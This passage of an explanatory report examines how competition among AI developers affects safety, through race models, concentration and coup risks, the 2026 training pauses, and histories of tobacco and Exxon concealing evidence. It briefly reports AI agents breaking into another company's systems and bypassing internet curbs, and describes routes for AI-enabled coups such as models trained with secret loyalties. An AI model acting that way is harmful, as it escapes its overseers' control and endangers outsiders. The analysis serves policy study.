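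More teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut back on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, that the race then ends, and that each team chooses its precautions once, without seeing what the others do. So far the race in frontier AI has had no such end, since no developer's model has stayed on top for long. Developers also watch one another's releases and can adjust in response. Some precautions even help a developer sell its product. For example, a bank won't buy a model that leaks its customers' data.

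### What newer models add

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share on speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect to be worse off if artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, is reached. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. When there are few firms, extra computing power can make development safer because each firm spends part of it on safety.

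Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on a similar race. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Going slower leaves more time for safety research, but the lab may lose a commercial prize to a faster rival. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks of catastrophe added up) by at least

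Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, κ the value of a month's head start in the contest, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term contains N because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term is what the lab hopes to take from its rivals. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 0.25 per cent a month for a single lab, 5.0 for two, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four.

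The table compares the probability of catastrophe in the two models, with µ = 1 and e = 1 in the older one. The figure for a single lab in the last column follows from the formula, in which a single lab has the same threshold as an industry under a common speed rule.

| Developers | Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown | Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities public | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
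| 1 | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 53% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 80% | 81% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 81% |

The close match is a coincidence, and none of these figures estimates real risk. Gan took the 75 per cent for three labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose κ so that three labs would race as fast as in the scenario. He also assumed that adding a lab creates no danger if every lab keeps the same pace. When he let each lab add its own danger, the total risk still rose with the number of labs in the cases he calculated.

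The relative changes in risk are more useful than the absolute levels. Going from five developers to two removes less than half of the risk in every column, and going from two to one removes most or all of the rest. A merger wave that stopped at two firms would therefore give up much of the competition for a modest gain in safety. A rule that bound all the labs would do much better in Gan's model, with a risk of 6 per cent and no mergers.

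Firms that can react to each other may not need to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time, while safety research advances steadily at a fraction of their top speed. Disaster becomes possible once the better model gets ahead of safety research. The firms race if that risk is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or waiting can last.

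Suppose that racing together raises both firms' profits by 4 per cent a year and that g is one half, so staying level with safety research gives up half of that growth. The firms then do better by going slowly together if racing brings an annual disaster risk above about 2 per cent. Even so, each may race if it expects the other to.

Secrecy is harmful in this model, the opposite of the 2013 result. A firm that can hide its progress can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more attractive. The two results differ because the teams in the older model can't respond to what they learn. For them, knowing about a close rival is only a reason to cut safety. *Information Hazards in AI Races* also describes effects in both directions. A developer may overestimate a rival and rush, or learn that it is far behind and drop out. Two or three firms are presumably easier to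 watch than twenty, which would be another advantage of having few.

There is a little evidence on how people behave in such races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

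The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, but found no significant difference. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high after the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although the evidence for this was weaker. The experiment supports the idea that people copy a reckless rival, but because every race had two players, it can't show whether five competitors are more dangerous than two.

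### Shared faults and concentrated power

The race models leave out what happens after the race, when millions of people use the winner's system. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) warn in *AI Safety and Competition* that if banks or hospitals rely on a few AI systems, one bug could disrupt many of these institutions at once.

Suppose that 100 hospitals use AI and that each model has a 1 per cent chance per year of a fault that shuts down every hospital using it. If all the hospitals use one model, they all shut down together about once a century. If they split equally among five models with unrelated faults, the chance of some shutdown rises to about 5 per cent a year, but a shutdown usually affects only 20 hospitals. The chance that all 100 shut down in the same year is one in 10 billion. In both cases an average of one hospital shuts down per year, but patients can go elsewhere only if some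 hospitals stay open.

The five models might all have the same fault, and then having several developers gives no protection against it. Developers use similar methods and much of the same public text, and some train their models on answers from a competitor's model. Five companies could therefore provide much less variety than expected, and a hospital's backup model could fail in the same way as its main one.

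Similar technology can also make the race worse. In the model by Choi and colleagues, two firms decide whether to release a product now or test it further. An early release wins customers from a rival whose product also turns out to be safe, which is more likely when the two products are similar. But when private testing is poor, each firm may wait for the other to try its product on the public, and both may release too late. The same logic gives outsiders a reason to want several developers, because they can use a fault in one company's model to look for faults in another's, but can't make such comparisons if there is only one developer.

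Critics think the largest danger of concentration is political. Korinek and Vipra warn that concentration could lead to an unprecedented accumulation of power as AI becomes more capable. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group might use such power to stage a coup. Coups have always needed the help of many soldiers and officials, and they can fail if enough of those people refuse. If AI systems did this work instead, plotters would need far fewer willing people.

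"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or company could deploy AI workers that obey only that person. Insiders at a developer could train secret loyalties into a model that the army and government later use. Or a small group could have sole access to the best systems for strategy, hacking and weapons design.

Having few developers makes the last two routes, secret loyalty and sole access, easier. A secret loyalty reaches further if every agency uses the same model, and sole access requires that nobody else has a comparable model. More developers would give other people the means to detect or resist a plot, but would also increase the number of insiders who could attempt one. Having more developers would help much less against a president who could order all of them to cooperate.

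Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, discussed authoritarian governments in a January 2026 essay and then wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves", as quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He pointed to the companies' data centres, expertise and daily contact with as many as hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. This is his judgement of what the companies could do, and he did not claim that any of them had done it.

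Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic, does not think more developers would solve the problem of concentrated power. According to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026), he argued in August that AI concentrates power because models improve with the resources spent on them, and that open-weight models merely move the power to whoever has the most chips. He prefers rules that constrain the frontier companies. He has an obvious interest in a solution that leaves Anthropic in place, but his point about chips is serious, because a hundred small developers couldn't do much to check a company with a thousand times their computing power.

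### Emissions tests and nuclear plants

Other industries show how competition affects safety when real companies make the decisions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28,001,355 vehicle-emissions tests at 11,423 private facilities in New York State. Because the price of a test was fixed, garages couldn't compete by charging less, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should have failed. A loyal customer might bring years of repair work.

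Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. To check that this reflected cheating and not cleaner cars, the researchers used a change in the testing rules. Cars built before 1996 took a tailpipe test, which a mechanic can defeat by temporarily altering the car or testing a cleaner one in its place. Newer cars had a computer that recorded faults. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the older cars, whose results were easier to manipulate. Each additional competitor, up to the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by a smaller amount each time. New garages were the most likely to become more lenient in response to competition, while garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less.

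The nuclear industry gives the opposite result. When states opened their electricity markets around 2000, about half of American commercial reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at those that utilities kept, which removes nationwide trends. The reactors that changed hands had fewer fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates were noisy because such events are rare, but safety at least did not get worse, even though the plants produced more electricity.

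Hausman's explanation is that a plant earns nothing while it is shut down. Under the old rules, a utility could often pass its costs on to customers, while an independent company lost the profit itself. This incentive works only because a strict regulator can close an unsafe plant. Her data can't measure the risk of a meltdown, which is the most important danger. An owner whose liability is limited has too little reason to prevent one.

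The two studies are compatible because a lenient garage gains customers while other people breathe the pollution, whereas a nuclear operator loses money when its reactor has an accident. Competition should therefore make AI developers more careful about faults that drive customers away, such as lost files or unreliable code, but less careful about harm to outsiders, especially when customers want a model that refuses fewer requests. For example, a company that released a model useful for cyberattacks might gain customers while others bore most of the damage.

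The comparison has limits because both studies involve mature technologies and neither concerns a race for a single large prize. Hausman's study also tests exposure to market prices, not the number of firms. The New York garages were inspectors, so they are more like a testing company that an AI developer hires and can replace than like the developer itself. Car makers are a closer match, and a study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* also linked fiercer competition to more cheating among them.

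Regulation can make competition safer, so neither result means that AI needs a monopoly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that drug companies compete hard but must test their products before sale, and face lawsuits and insurers if those products cause harm. It found these restraints weak or missing for most AI. Without them, the garages' behaviour is probably the better guide to AI's most serious risks.

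### The pauses of 2026

Developers' decisions in 2026 are early evidence of how much competition reduces caution in practice. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy closely resembles the 2013 model with public capabilities, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

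The August pauses seem to support the opposite view. After its AI agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own incidents, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

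Competition did not make pausing impossible, but a short pause barely lowers a lab's chance of winning, even in a model where the labs race hard. With Gan's numbers, a lab that arrives two weeks behind two equal rivals has a 32.6 per cent chance of winning the prize instead of 33.3 per cent. Arriving a year late would cut its chance to 17 per cent. A company could sensibly accept the first loss and refuse the second, so the August pauses are weak evidence of whether either developer would stop for a year.

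The companies also had self-interested reasons to pause. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new rules and lost customers, much as a nuclear operator loses income after an accident. The incidents may also have convinced managers that the danger was greater than they had thought, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model can turn a race into mutual restraint. Under either explanation, the developers became more cautious because their own expected losses rose. A much harder test would be for a developer to stop before any incident, for long enough to lose business, while its rivals continued.

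Whether one developer's pause slows the others may depend on how many there are. UChicago News reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, rivals slow down when one firm can convincingly commit to more caution. Gan finds, however, that when N labs start out even, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins. Otherwise, it can make them speed up. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be more than 3 times as large, and with five, more than 15 times. OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other, but each was responding to its own incidents, so it is unclear from the timing whether either company's caution encouraged the other's.

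## What did tobacco and energy companies know, and how did they conceal it?

Outsiders could follow the pauses of 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic chose to announce them. Tobacco and energy companies also held evidence of harm, but for decades they told the public something different from what their own scientists reported. The cigarette companies concealed evidence by withholding it, delaying its release, and contradicting it in public. After a nine-month trial, a federal judge found most of the government's fraud allegations against them proved. Exxon published much of its climate research, so the case against it is mainly that its executives contradicted its scientists. No court has yet decided after a trial whether those contradictions deceived the public.

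### The evidence on smoking by 1953

The surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a study in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In Britain that year, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared 649 men who had lung cancer with 649 male hospital patients who did not. Only 2 of the men with cancer were non-smokers, against 27 of the others. The odds of being a smoker were therefore 647 to 2 in one group and 622 to 27 in the other, which gives an odds ratio of

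(647/2) / (622/27) ≈ 14

For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, so smokers seemed to get lung cancer about 14 times as often as non-smokers. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on two non-smokers, and a comparison like this can't rule out that some other difference between the groups explains the result. But other studies found the same pattern, and the risk rose with the number of cigarettes smoked.

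The companies usually replied that statistics cannot prove a cause. This argument became harder to defend in December 1953, when Ernst Wynder, Evarts Graham and Adele Croninger published an experiment in which they painted tar from cigarette smoke on the backs of mice. Of the animals, 44 per cent developed cancer. The experiment showed that something in the tar could cause cancer, although it tested mouse skin rather than human lungs.

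In February 1953, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, the maker of Camel, reviewed the research and concluded that clinical data "tend to confirm the relationship between heavy and prolonged tobacco smoking" and lung cancer. Teague drew on published work, so Reynolds had no secret proof at this point, but the public didn't know that a company scientist had found the evidence persuasive.

### The Frank Statement

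In mid-December 1953, the heads of most of the large American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. Liggett & Myers stayed away. The others hired John W. Hill, who ran the public-relations firm Hill & Knowlton. Hill persuaded them that they would gain more by supporting science than by shunning it, because they could fund and publicize researchers who doubted that smoking caused disease. His staff interviewed the companies' research directors, one of whom said, "It's fortunate for us that cigarettes are a habit they can't break."

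On 4 January 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. It said that medical authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer and that nobody had proved cigarettes were one of the causes. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health". They called their customers' health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research through a new joint body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

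In 1954, a tobacco company could honestly have said that the link between smoking and disease was an open question. Judge Gladys Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, found that evidence against smoking grew between 1953 and 1964 but that scientists had not yet reached a consensus. However, she also found that the companies began a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny and distort the link, even though their internal documents recognised it. They deceived the public by presenting the evidence as much weaker than their own staff thought it was.

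US Surgeon General Leroy Burney stated in 1957 that excessive smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and in 1959 he called smoking a principal factor in the disease's rise, according to *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes*. In January 1964, after a long review of the evidence, his successor's advisory committee concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. Kessler treated that report as the scientific consensus. Smokers had heard official warnings years before the 1964 report, but they had also heard the companies contradict those warnings.

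### What the joint committee funded

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964, spent close to $300 million on research over four decades. Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who thought heredity was important in cancer. His deputy, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*. That foundation had funded research supporting its industry's position since 1943, so Hockett could have brought its methods with him, though his appointment alone doesn't prove it.

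Most of the council's grants went to university scientists, and much of their work was sound. The problem was the choice of subjects, because even an excellent study of how cells divide or how heredity affects tumours may not help a smoker understand the risks of cigarettes. The council could therefore point to millions of dollars in independent research while its spokesmen continued to describe the main question as unanswered. Yet when K. Michael Cummings and colleagues surveyed scientists whom the council was funding in 1989, more than 90 per cent of those who replied thought that smoking was an addiction that caused serious and often fatal disease.

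According to Kessler's opinion, company executives and lawyers directed some of the joint research, through "special projects" at the council and separate accounts that the lawyers controlled. The opinion also describes the use of such projects to develop witnesses. A lawyer preparing for a trial wants an expert who will raise doubts about the plaintiff's case, and research chosen for that purpose tends to look for other causes of a smoker's illness.

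### What the companies wrote in private

In 1955, a television interviewer asked Little whether anyone had found cancer-causing agents in cigarettes. He answered, "None whatever." A year later Alan Rodgman, a chemist at Reynolds, reported internally that cigarette smoke contained several chemicals from a family known to include carcinogens. Little may not have known what Reynolds was finding, so the contrast is stronger evidence against Reynolds than against him. In 1962, Rodgman called the evidence against cigarette smoke "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". He also complained that much of the company's data remained unpublished because it concerned cancer-causing compounds.

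In the clearest case of withholding, the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson decided in 1963 not to give the Surgeon General's advisory committee research on how nicotine affects the body. Its parent company, British American Tobacco, had paid for the research. Brown & Williamson's general counsel, Addison Yeaman, wrote that July: "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug."

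The committee's 1964 report described smoking as a habit, not an addiction, and the Surgeon General did not call nicotine addictive until 1988. The company had deliberately kept the research from the committee. Nobody can know whether it would have changed the committee's conclusion, since the committee defined addiction more narrowly than people do today.

By the late 1960s, some company staff wrote openly about doubt as a strategy. A Brown & Williamson executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." In 1972 Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, a lobbying group, described the industry's approach over nearly 20 years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". The same year, a vice-president of Philip Morris told a newspaper that the company would stop making cigarettes if they were harmful.

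Quotations like these come from an archive of millions of pages, and anyone searching that much paper for embarrassing sentences will find some. An employee's memo also doesn't prove what the board believed. The main protection against cherry-picking is that the companies had nine months in court to show, with their own witnesses and documents, that the quotations were misleading.

### The alleged agreement on animal research

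If one tobacco company had shown that its cigarettes caused tumours in animals, all of them would have had trouble defending their products. Plaintiffs later alleged that the companies had therefore agreed not to do such research in their own laboratories. The main evidence is "The Need for Biological Research by Philip Morris Research and Development", a November 1968 paper by research director Helmut Wakeham that the U.S. Department of Justice included in a review of the industry's internal documents. Wakeham referred to a "gentleman's agreement" in the industry but believed that some companies were doing more biological research in-house anyway.

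Wakeham's paper supports the claim that the companies had an understanding, but also suggests that they did not keep to it very well. The companies denied any such agreement. Reynolds had a laboratory where scientists exposed animals to smoke, but closed it in 1970 and dismissed the staff. Philip Morris bought a research institute in Cologne in 1971, where animal work could continue far from American courts. These decisions are consistent with an agreement, but also with each company separately fearing lawsuits.

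The coordination later became international. In June 1977, 13 years after the Surgeon General's report, executives from several American and European companies met in England for what they called Operation Berkshire. They agreed on the position that the link between smoking and disease remained controversial, and they set up the International Committee on Smoking Issues to defend it.

### The leaked Brown & Williamson papers

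In April 1994, the chief executives of seven tobacco companies, including Thomas Sandefur of Brown & Williamson, testified to Congress that they believed nicotine was not addictive. Within weeks, the *New York Times* was reporting on internal Brown & Williamson papers, including Yeaman's 1963 memo. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for the company, had secretly copied about 4,000 pages.

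An anonymous sender also mailed a set to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Glantz and his colleagues analysed the papers in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in July 1995, after the company had failed to force the university to return them. Critics could already show that the companies' statements were wrong, and they could now use the papers to show that people in at least one company had known it. This matters in a fraud case because a false statement is not fraudulent if the speaker believes it.

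### The settlement and the judgment

Many states had sued the companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. On 23 November 1998, 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that, with the amounts adjusted for inflation and the number of cigarettes sold. The states gave up their claims in return, and the companies admitted no wrongdoing.

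The agreement banned billboards, cartoons and marketing aimed at minors. It dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute, required the companies to put documents from the lawsuits on public websites, and forbade them to conspire to suppress research on smoking and health. The leading companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, so smokers paid much of the cost of the settlement. Other terms made it more expensive for new manufacturers to enter the market.

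The federal government sued tobacco companies in September 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law designed to fight organised crime. RICO covers people who run an enterprise through a pattern of crimes, in this case alleged fraud by mail, telephone and broadcast. The government had to prove that the companies intended to defraud smokers and worked together to do it, because false statements alone were not enough. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that the government had not met RICO's specific requirements or the requirements for the remedies it wanted.

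On 17 August 2006, Kessler ruled that the companies had devised and carried out a scheme to defraud smokers "in most, but not all" of the areas the government had alleged. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. They had marketed "light" cigarettes as less harmful when they knew otherwise, denied marketing to the young, and disputed the dangers of second-hand smoke although their own research pointed to those dangers. According to extracts republished by Clear The Air, she also found that they controlled nicotine levels to keep smokers addicted and denied doing so.

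The remedies were weak for a finding of fraud on this scale. An appeals court had ruled in 2005 that RICO did not allow the government to take the companies' past profits, of which it had sought $280 billion, so Kessler could only order steps to prevent future fraud. She told the companies to stop using words such as "light" and "low tar", to publish corrections on television and in 35 newspapers, and to pay the government's legal costs, according to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*. She exempted Liggett, which had broken with the others in 1997 and acknowledged that smoking causes disease.

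Because of appeals, the companies did not have to put the corrections on their websites and cigarette packs until 2018, or in about 200,000 shops until 2023, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Racketeering Verdict*. The corrections reached the shops 69 years after the Frank Statement. Each correction begins with a statement that a federal court ordered it (Wigmore, *RICO Decision Against the Tobacco Companies*). An appeals court had removed Kessler's wording that the companies had deliberately deceived the public.

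### How good were Exxon's climate forecasts?

In July 1977, the Exxon scientist James Black told the company's management committee that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Exxon then started a serious research programme in which it equipped a tanker to measure carbon dioxide over the ocean, and its scientists built climate models with academic colleagues. A 1982 briefing, which Exxon labelled "proprietary information" and circulated widely among managers, contained a forecast of warming through the 21st century.

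Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate Exxon's warming forecasts were in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They examined 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications from Exxon and its successor, ExxonMobil, and found usable temperature projections in 12 of them, dating from 1977 to 2003. Those 12 documents contained 16 projections, 12 of them from models that company scientists had built or run. The researchers compared each projection with the warming that followed, up to 2019 if the projection extended that far.

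The researchers first compared the forecast and observed rates of warming per decade. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero. Ten of the 16 projections met this test, or 63 per cent, but some were high, low and central versions of the same forecast. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, 10 of 12 met it, or 83 per cent.

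A forecast can also go wrong because it assumes the wrong emissions, even if it has the physics right. To allow for this, they calculated how much warming each model implied for a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

Here ΔT is the change in temperature and ΔF is the change in radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. A doubling of carbon dioxide adds about 3.7 watts. Suppose a model predicted 1 °C of warming from 2 watts of forcing, but the real figures were 0.8 °C and 1.6 watts. Both pairs of figures give 1.85 °C per doubling, so the model correctly predicted the climate's response to forcing and its only error was in emissions. Of the 16 projections, 12 (75 per cent) passed this test.

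Forecasts with wide margins of error pass such tests more easily, so the researchers also calculated a skill score, which compares a forecast's typical error with the error from assuming no warming. The score ranges from zero for a forecast no better than that assumption to 100 per cent for a perfect one. The company's projections averaged 67 per cent and those from its own models averaged 72 per cent, while 18 academic and government projections averaged 69 per cent. The forecasts that NASA's James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

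On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20 °C per decade, plus or minus 0.04, and the independent scientists 0.19 °C, plus or minus 0.03. The 1982 briefing can also be checked in a simpler way. It implied that 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would make the world 1.3 °C warmer than 450 would. Warming rises with the logarithm of the concentration, so the warming per doubling is

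1.3 / log₂(600/450) ≈ 3.1 °C

The best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, was 3 °C in 2021.

The study makes a convincing case that Exxon's scientists understood global warming, although the researchers are not neutral. Supran and Oreskes disclosed that they had given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and had supported campaigns to sell oil shares. Still, anyone can check their method, since the documents and temperature records are public. The study tells us less about what the executives believed, because managers receive many forecasts, and a good one from 1982 looks more certain now than it did then.

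### What the company told the public

A 1988 Exxon memo proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. The uncertainty was real, but the company's own scientists had put limits on it. Their average projection was 0.16 to 0.24 °C of warming per decade, a margin of about 21 per cent, so even the low end showed warming. Yet in 2000, chief executive Lee Raymond wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013.

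Supran and colleagues found similar contradictions on more specific points. Ten internal reports and one publication from 1979 to 1985 estimated when human-caused warming would become detectable, and the median estimate was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence. In 2004, ExxonMobil still said that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change. It also cited 1970s worries about global cooling as a reason for doubt, though Black's briefing had shown that warming would outweigh any natural cooling.

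Five ExxonMobil studies estimated how much carbon the world could emit while limiting warming to about 2 °C. Staying within that amount would mean leaving some oil and gas unsold, but Supran and colleagues found no sign that ExxonMobil warned investors or the public of this. Failing to warn them is a weaker charge than contradicting its own research, because some of the studies were published and investors could have worked out the consequence themselves.

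In 2017, Supran and Oreskes compared a larger set of documents, including paid opinion pieces that Mobil and later ExxonMobil placed in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004. About 80 per cent of the internal documents and 83 per cent of the scientific papers acknowledged that climate change was real and caused by people, after allowing for reasonable doubt. Only 12 per cent of the newspaper pieces did, while 81 per cent expressed doubt. The contrast mattered because far more voters and politicians read the newspaper than read climate journals.

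### Trade groups and electric utilities

Oil companies also spoke through industry groups. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main trade association, had known about possible warming since at least the 1950s. In 1989, oil, coal, car and electricity companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. It told journalists and politicians that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. But in a 1995 draft for its members, the coalition's own technical advisers wrote that the basic science of the greenhouse effect "is well established and cannot be denied".

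The draft also explained why the theories of prominent sceptics did not convincingly challenge mainstream climate science, but the coalition left that passage out of the final version. BP, Shell and Ford quit the coalition in the late 1990s, and it disbanded in 2002. Like the tobacco committee, the coalition let competitors cast doubt on science without putting their own names to every statement, but it focused on lobbying and had no comparable research programme.

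Electric utilities have received less attention, although they burned much of the coal. Emily Williams and colleagues examined industry documents from 1968 to 2019 in a 2022 paper. In 1968, the president's science adviser, Donald Hornig, warned the utilities' annual convention about carbon dioxide and the climate. The speech shows only that the industry had heard a warning, which is weaker evidence than Exxon's own calculations. Utilities and their research institute studied the problem in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1991, some utilities helped pay for a test advertising campaign whose stated aim was to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". Williams and colleagues found that the industry later moved from denying the science to arguing for delay.

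### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil rejects the conclusion that it knew about climate change and hid it. It says that its critics take sentences out of context, that its understanding developed along with everyone else's, and that its scientists published their work and contributed to the IPCC's reports. Five of the 12 documents with projections were indeed peer-reviewed papers. The most accurate projection, with a skill score of 99 per cent, appeared in a 1985 US Department of Energy volume. The company is unlikely to have given its work to the government if it was trying to keep its science secret.

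This answers the charge of withholding well, but it doesn't explain why executives told the public that the science was too uncertain to support conclusions their own scientists had published. ExxonMobil also objected to the 2017 comparison because the early newspaper pieces came from Mobil, while the internal papers came mostly from Exxon, and the two did not merge until 1999. Supran and Oreskes responded in 2020 by analyzing the companies separately, and kept their conclusion. The objection still matters for Mobil before the merger, because Mobil could not have concealed what only Exxon knew.

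ExxonMobil also cites its victory in New York. The state's attorney general had accused it of telling investors that it planned for a higher future cost of carbon regulation than it used internally. Justice Barry Ostrager ruled in December 2019 that the state had failed to prove that the company misled any reasonable investor. But he also wrote that this was "a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and his ruling did not address whether the company had misled the public about climate science.

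### Where the climate suits stand

Boulder, Colorado, and the surrounding county sued Exxon and Suncor in 2018 for the cost of adapting to climate change. They accuse the companies of misleading the public about their products while profiting from unchecked sales, and the companies deny wrongdoing (Reuters, 2026, *US Supreme Court to hear Exxon and Suncor bid to toss*). The US Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026. Its decision could determine whether more than two dozen similar claims go ahead (Kusnetz, 2026, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*). The Court had not ruled by 19 November, when a court official in Washington State was still waiting for its decision (Riley, 2026, *Oil Giants Fight For Quick Appeal Of Tribal Climate Suit Order*).

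The main dispute is about which law applies. Exxon and Suncor say pollution crossing state borders is a federal matter, so Colorado can't use its own law to make them pay for emissions from around the world. Boulder says it wants compensation for injuries in Colorado that deceptive marketing helped cause. National Law Review's *Suncor v. Boulder County* explains that the outcome could depend on how the justices characterise the suit. They could also rule that the case reached them too early.

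Justice Samuel Alito did not take part, and Boulder's suit can proceed if the other eight justices split evenly, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. None of these outcomes would settle whether the companies deceived anyone. A broad ruling for the companies would probably keep that question from ever reaching a jury in many of the cases.

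Other courts have disagreed about whether federal law takes precedence over climate suits. State courts dismissed suits from Annapolis, Charleston and New Jersey on that ground, while Honolulu's suit survived and is moving towards trial, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Review of Boulder Case Could Shape the Future*. In November 2026, two Native American tribes in Washington State defeated the oil companies' bid for a quick appeal, according to Adlin (2026) in *Oil Titans Lose Quick Appeal Bid In Wash. Tribal Climate Case*. Victims of a 2021 typhoon in the Philippines are suing Shell in London over its emissions and its alleged funding of climate denial. Shell calls that suit "baseless", according to John in *Big Oil, Climate Change, and a 'Smoking Gun'*.

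Massachusetts has the most developed case about ExxonMobil's own statements. In an April 2026 filing, the state disclosed a 1992 company paper that predicted easier and cheaper offshore drilling in the Arctic as the ice thinned. The filing also disclosed testimony from Joseph Weissman, a scientist in ExxonMobil's former algae-fuel programme, who called claims in a company press release "patently false". These details come from a campaigner's article in Truthout, *New Documents Expose Exxon's Attempt to Suppress Damning Climate Evidence*, and the court has not yet weighed them. ExxonMobil accused the state's lawyer of showing a witness a photograph of an advertisement with the disclaimer cropped out, which the lawyer called a mistake, according to Legal Newsline's *Exxon*.

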